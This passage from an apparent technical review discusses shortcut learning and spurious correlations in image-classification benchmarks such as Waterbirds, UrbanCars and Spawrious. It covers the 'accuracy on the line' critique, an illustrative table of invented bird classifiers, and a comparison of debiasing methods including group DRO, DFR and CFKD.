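A different criticism concerns benchmarks on which ordinary training already works well. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, study tests in which a model is trained on data from one source and scored on data from another. On many popular benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on new data from the training source (in-distribution accuracy) also have higher accuracy on the other source (out-of-distribution accuracy), a pattern known as "accuracy on the line".

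Salaudeen and colleagues argue that this pattern often shows a fault in the test, though some researchers have taken it as evidence that shortcuts rarely matter in practice. If using a shortcut raises accuracy on the training source and lowers it on the new one, the models that rely on it most should do well on the training source and badly on the new one. When this doesn't happen, the shortcut may not lower accuracy on the new data. They call such a benchmark misspecified, meaning that it doesn't test what it is supposed to.

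Three invented bird classifiers illustrate the argument. In-distribution accuracy assumes that 95% of pictures have matching backgrounds. The last two columns are for data in which 90% and 5% match, respectively.

| Classifier | Matched pictures | Mismatched pictures | In-distribution | 90% matching | 5% matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 50% | 88.0% | 86.0% | 52.0% |
| Relies on background | 99% | 60% | 97.1% | 95.1% | 62.0% |
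| Relies on bird | 97% | 85% | 96.4% | 95.8% | 85.6% |

If a researcher tested only the first two models, higher in-distribution accuracy would go with higher accuracy on every kind of new data. Comparing the last two gives the opposite result, but with 90% matching the difference between them is under a point, which would be easy to miss among many models of varying quality. The difference grows to nearly 24 points with 5% matching. A benchmark therefore needs a large enough change in the spurious correlation to reveal this pattern, and its results also depend on which models researchers test.

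Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical case of the same problem. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to use chest tubes as a cue, but doctors insert these tubes after making the diagnosis. The model will seem reliable if tubes are as common in the test data as in the training data, but it could miss patients who have not been treated yet.

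Salaudeen and colleagues examined datasets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most showed accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's account of the work doesn't discuss Waterbirds, but we can make a rough check with the results of the original Waterbirds experiment, using weighted average accuracy as the in-distribution measure and worst-group accuracy as the measure under shift. Higher average accuracy went with higher worst-group accuracy among the three ERM networks, but with lower worst-group accuracy among the three group DRO networks. Six networks are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that average accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds once the comparison includes methods that discourage the shortcut. In this respect, Waterbirds is closer to the kind of benchmark Salaudeen and colleagues want than to the kind they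 criticise.

Their argument is compatible with that of Bell and colleagues. Both require a benchmark to penalise models that use the shortcut. Bell and colleagues check this by comparing an ordinary network with a reweighted one, and Salaudeen and colleagues by comparing accuracies across many models. The two checks could still give different results. On Waterbirds, an analysis of only ERM networks of varying quality might show accuracy on the line even though $K$ is high.

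Both teams also warn against averaging scores over unrelated benchmarks. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this warning to averages within a single test set. It introduces a method that searches for test examples on which higher in-distribution accuracy predicts lower accuracy. In widely used benchmarks, the method found such subsets, some containing more than half of the test set. Such a search could pick up chance patterns, so it matters that the examples in each subset also had something recognisable in common. No such search is necessary for Waterbirds, because its creators decided in advance which pictures would contradict the shortcut.

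### More than one shortcut, and shortcuts learned late

Waterbirds has one intended shortcut, the background, which its creators labelled in every picture. UrbanCars, a dataset from 2023, has two. A network has to tell city cars from country cars in pictures where the background and a second object both usually match the type of car. Some methods that made networks rely less on one of these cues made them rely more on the other.

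If both the background and a second object predict the class, balancing the groups by background alone leaves the second object as a shortcut. Labelling both cues solves this problem but can leave very few pictures in which both are mismatched. If each cue independently matched the class in 95% of pictures, both would be mismatched in only 0.25% of them, or about 12 pictures across two classes in a training set the size of Waterbirds. A method that reaches 90% on Waterbirds may therefore have learned to ignore the one shortcut labelled in its training data, without becoming any better at ignoring shortcuts in general.

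Spawrious, the collection of generated dog pictures, includes a harder kind of pairing called many-to-many. For example, bulldogs and dachshunds might appear only in jungles and deserts during training, while corgis and labradors appear only in snow and on beaches. The background narrows the answer to two breeds, so a network has to learn something about the dogs to choose between them. But it may learn only enough to tell apart the two breeds that share a background. When the test pictures swap the backgrounds between the pairs, that network will choose from the wrong pair. One reason for building Spawrious was that group DRO already scored about 90% on Waterbirds, which left little room to measure further progress.

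Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied shortcuts that networks learn later in training. These are a problem for methods such as JTT, because the first network may stop training before it has learned the shortcut. It will then mostly misclassify pictures that are difficult for other reasons, and training on extra copies of them won't discourage the shortcut. Bell and colleagues also note that ERM could be surprisingly robust with enough tuning in Joshi and colleagues' comparison, much as Idrissi and colleagues had found on Waterbirds.

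### A comparison with scarce and skewed data

The Waterbirds validation set includes 599 pictures of birds on mismatched backgrounds, and many of the methods tested on the benchmark depend on these pictures. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five methods under conditions closer to those in medicine, where labelled data are often scarce. They used small synthetic and real datasets with extremely strong spurious correlations, and kept the same correlations in the validation data. They made two versions of each dataset, one with the shortcut distributed symmetrically across the classes and one with it distributed asymmetrically.

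They started each time with a network that had already learned the shortcut, then tried to correct it. Two of the methods were group DRO and DFR. The other three use techniques for explaining a network's predictions:

- P-ClArC estimates the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the shortcut, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC estimates the same direction, then trains the network further with a penalty for being sensitive to it.
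- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, or CFKD, makes small changes to a picture until the network's answer flips, and uses the changed pictures as extra training data.

CFKD might show that a bird classifier changes its answer to "landbird" when trees replace the water behind a gull. Adding the edited picture to the training set with the label "waterbird" would supply the kind of example the original data lacked. Group DRO and DFR can only give more weight to the mismatched pictures that already exist, which is a serious limitation when there are very few.

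The methods based on explanations generally did better than group DRO and DFR, and CFKD improved accuracy most consistently. On Waterbirds, by contrast, group DRO and DFR are usually among the strongest methods. But Bender also co-invented CFKD, so a comparison by researchers with no stake in any of the methods would be stronger evidence. Group DRO might also have done better if it had trained the networks from the start.

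CFKD was the only one of the five methods that didn't need group labels. Delzer and Bender tested the other four twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from their automatic clustering tool, which performed poorly when a group was very small.
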